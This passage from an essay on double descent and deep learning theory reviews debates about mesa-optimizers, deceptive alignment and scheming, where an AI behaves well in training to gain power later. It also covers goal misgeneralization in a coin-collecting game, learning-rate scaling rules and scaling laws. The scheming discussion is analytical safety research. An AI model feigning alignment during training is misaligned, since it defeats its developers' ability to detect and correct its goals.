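This mattered to Hubinger because a preference for compact solutions might favour mesa-optimizers, which are trained networks that themselves search for actions scoring well on some internal objective. A search procedure can be a compact way to produce many good answers, but its objective might differ from the one the developers intended. Hubinger also worried that this preference could encourage deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during training in order to pursue other aims later.

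Rohin Shah did not accept that double descent holds for networks in general, and so did not accept that larger models are simpler. Shah also expected powerful AI systems to have far more data than they could fit exactly, which would keep them below the interpolation threshold. Shah added that humans are probably below it too and should count as mesa-optimizers, so the case for expecting mesa-optimizers shouldn't depend on double descent.

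Hubinger and Shah also disagreed about a Bayesian model of the curve. Hubinger imagined a learner that picks the most probable hypothesis from a growing set. It improves at first by finding hypotheses that fit the data better and, once it can fit all the data, by finding exact fits that were more plausible before seeing the data. Shah objected that a Bayesian learner takes plausibility into account from the start and might never fit the noise. Hubinger agreed about the Bayesian case but suspected that real training gives too much weight to fit relative to plausibility.

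Another commenter asked what "simple" meant. It could mean smooth or having a short description, and a function can have one property without the other. A tall square wave is easy to describe but not smooth, and a penalty on large weights makes a function smoother without shortening its description. This objection points to a weakness, because the theory of linear models shows only that the coefficients get smaller. When the labels contain random noise, every exact fit must also encode that noise, so extra width cannot shorten that part of the description.

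Hubinger had partly anticipated this, conceding in the post that larger networks probably don't have lower Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that produces them), because their weights contain so much noise. Hubinger suggested that their "essential complexity" might be lower, but gave no way to measure it. The best later evidence for Hubinger's view comes from Lotfi and colleagues, whose bound based on compressed size fell along with the test error as networks grew.

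Even if large networks are compressible, they don't necessarily contain a search procedure. The same commenter compared inferring search from compressibility to concluding that a cat is probably a dog because both are mammals. Another reply pointed out that a search is compact because it repeats the same steps in a loop. An ordinary feedforward network has no loops, so it needs separate weights for each repetition, and the search is no longer compact.

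In the comments on *Understanding “Deep Double Descent”*, one participant later favoured the account of Yang and colleagues, in which the second fall in test error reflects falling variance, and guessed that Hubinger's arguments wouldn't hold up under it. I think that guess is too strong, because Hubinger's claim that it matters which solutions training favours is compatible with falling variance. His claim about mesa-optimizers has much less support, and error curves provide no direct evidence about it.

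Belrose and Pope drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same failed forecast. They were responding to an argument that training will probably produce a schemer, an AI system that behaves well in training as part of a plan to gain power, because very many goals could motivate a schemer and only a few would make a system benign. They replied that networks should overfit by the same reasoning. In one example, a network learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 of 100 million possible problems. Among all the functions that get those 992 right, the share that also get most of the others right is too small for standard software to compute, yet networks still learn to add. Belrose and Pope concluded that such counts are worthless as evidence, and put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 percent or less.

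Hubinger and others answered that a sensible count weights each possibility by how likely training is to reach it. Simple functions correspond to many more parameter settings, so a weighted count predicts that networks generalize, and it can still be applied to goals. Another reply was that a schemer gives the right answers during training whatever its goal is, so good test results aren't evidence against scheming. These replies defeat the unweighted argument, as Belrose and Pope wanted, but they also show why the failure of the overfitting forecast can't justify putting the probability of scheming as low as 0.1 percent.

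Anthropic's earlier work on how networks pack many features into few neurons had covered only networks with unlimited data. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023), Henighan, Carter and colleagues turned to overfitting because they thought interpretability researchers might need to understand it.

### From one surprise to the next

A list of surprises can't show how often rules fail at larger scale, because it leaves out the rules that held. Steinhardt acknowledges in a footnote that selection and recency may have affected his four examples, but expects a more careful list to support the same conclusion. The gaps between the examples' dates are 20 years, five years and one year. Failures that were becoming more frequent would produce this pattern, but so would a writer in 2022 remembering events from 2021 better than events from 1985. Double descent is also subject to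 selection. It became famous because it contradicted a textbook rule, and researchers rarely write papers about a textbook rule that still holds when networks double in size again.

The success of large networks was also a pleasant surprise. People had expected them to fail, so the mistake mostly wasted time. Wrongly predicting that a network will behave well could do much more harm. The direction of this mistake is poor evidence about the direction of the next one, because the old account left out training's tendency to reach some exact fits to the data rather than others, and such a tendency can hurt as well as help. Researchers also tend to drop methods that disappoint at scale, so the surprises they remember are disproportionately good ones.

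Test error is also only an average. A model that fails on one input in 10,000 has an error rate of 0.01 percent whether those failures are trivial or disastrous.

Two models can have the same test error and still have learned different things. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay cited an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, who trained an AI player on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The player learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. On new levels with the coin in its usual place, the two behaviours earn the same score, so a plot of test error against model size would look the same for both. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels fixed the problem. This is encouraging, as the commenter said, but the fix requires knowing which wrong behaviour to look for.

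### What theory predicted before anyone measured it

Theory has a mixed record on double descent itself. Vallet and colleagues saw the peak in experiments a year before Opper and colleagues derived it, though the derivation came ten years before Duin's curves on real data. Theory was more useful for finding ways to remove the peak. Heckel and Yilmaz used linear models to derive one remedy, evening out learning speeds, and Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues used them to derive another, tuning the penalty on large weights. Both remedies then largely removed the peak in real networks.

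The best example of a successful prediction about larger networks concerns the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps in training. With the usual settings, the best learning rate falls as a network gets wider, so developers have to search for it again at each size. Theorists studied the limit of infinite width to find out how the settings must change with width for training to remain stable while the hidden units still learn useful features.

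Much of the answer depends on how sums grow. If 10,000 hidden units each contribute +1 or −1 at random, the total is typically about 100 in size, the square root of their number. If training gives the contributions the same sign, the total is 10,000 in size. Dividing the output by the square root of the width therefore keeps the output at a reasonable size at the start of training, but it also puts a very wide network in the lazy regime, where the features hardly change. Dividing by the width itself makes the weights move further, so the network learns features.

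In 2021, Greg Yang and Edward Hu worked out matching rules for every layer. Under these rules, the best learning rate should barely change as the network widens. Tests on Transformers of different widths confirmed this, so developers can tune the learning rate on a small network and reuse it in a large one. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the theory concerns infinite width and doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at practical sizes.

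Theory has also produced rules for batch size. With stochastic gradient descent, doubling both the batch size and the learning rate while halving the number of steps leaves the course of training almost unchanged. Practitioners used this rule before theorists explained it, but the explanation led to a different rule for optimizers such as Adam. Their learning rate should grow with the square root of the batch size, so it should only double when the batch is four times as large.

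For networks in the lazy regime, theorists can predict the test error itself from the structure of the data. These predictions often overestimate how many examples ordinary networks need, because lazy networks don't learn features. This is a smaller version of classical theory's mistake, but theorists now know where their predictions stop applying.

The most widely used forecasts come from scaling laws, which describe how a model's test loss falls as a power of its size, its data or the computation used to train it. Nguyen notes that these laws hold across many orders of magnitude, so developers can estimate the final loss before paying for a large training run. But developers first have to measure the exponent on smaller models. According to Simon and colleagues, no theory can yet reliably predict it from the data and the architecture in realistic settings.

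### Whether deep learning theory now predicts

Simon and colleagues are optimistic that a "mechanics" of learning will predict averages and other coarse quantities, much as the physics of gases does without tracking each molecule. Their main reason is that researchers know the exact equations of training and can record every weight at every step, which few other sciences can match. They also want the theory's limits stated explicitly, as those of the textbook rule about large models were not. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* similarly stresses simplified models with clearly stated ranges of validity.

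They admit that theory still plays little part in everyday practice. Critics go further, saying that most of this research explains effects people had already observed, and that engineers could have found the learning-rate rule by experiment or with a much simpler model. The critics may be right, but a rule that correctly forecasts how larger networks behave is still useful.

Many theorists believe that a finite network is a rough approximation to an infinite one, so enlarging it mainly reduces the approximation error. Geiger and colleagues explained the second descent similarly, attributing it to random variation between networks that shrinks as they widen. Simon and colleagues say this belief would be refuted if finite size had a general benefit that nothing else could provide. In experiments by d'Ascoli and colleagues, ensembles of networks that could learn features did best near the threshold.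 This may be evidence against the belief, but a few experiments on simplified images are far from enough to refute it.

Nguyen is more cautious and counts only infinite-width theory and scaling laws as frameworks that extrapolate meaningfully. Most predictions about deep learning hold only in settings close to the ones where researchers found them, unlike the law of gravity, which applies to both a falling stone and the Moon's orbit. No theory reliably predicts when a network will generalize or when a new input is too unlike its training data.

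Some critics conclude that the field needs a theory of data more than a theory of training. Simon and colleagues think it needs both. The linear models support their view, because predicting whether the largest model would be best required knowing how the signal was spread over the features as well as the method.

Forecasting behaviour would require still more. In a 2025 talk, *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Jesse Hoogland compared AI with early steam engines, which people built before they had the science to prevent disasters. Researchers in singular learning theory try to connect the training data to the structures that form inside a network, and those structures to how the network generalizes. Hoogland hopes the theory could eventually help developers choose training data that produce the behaviour they want.
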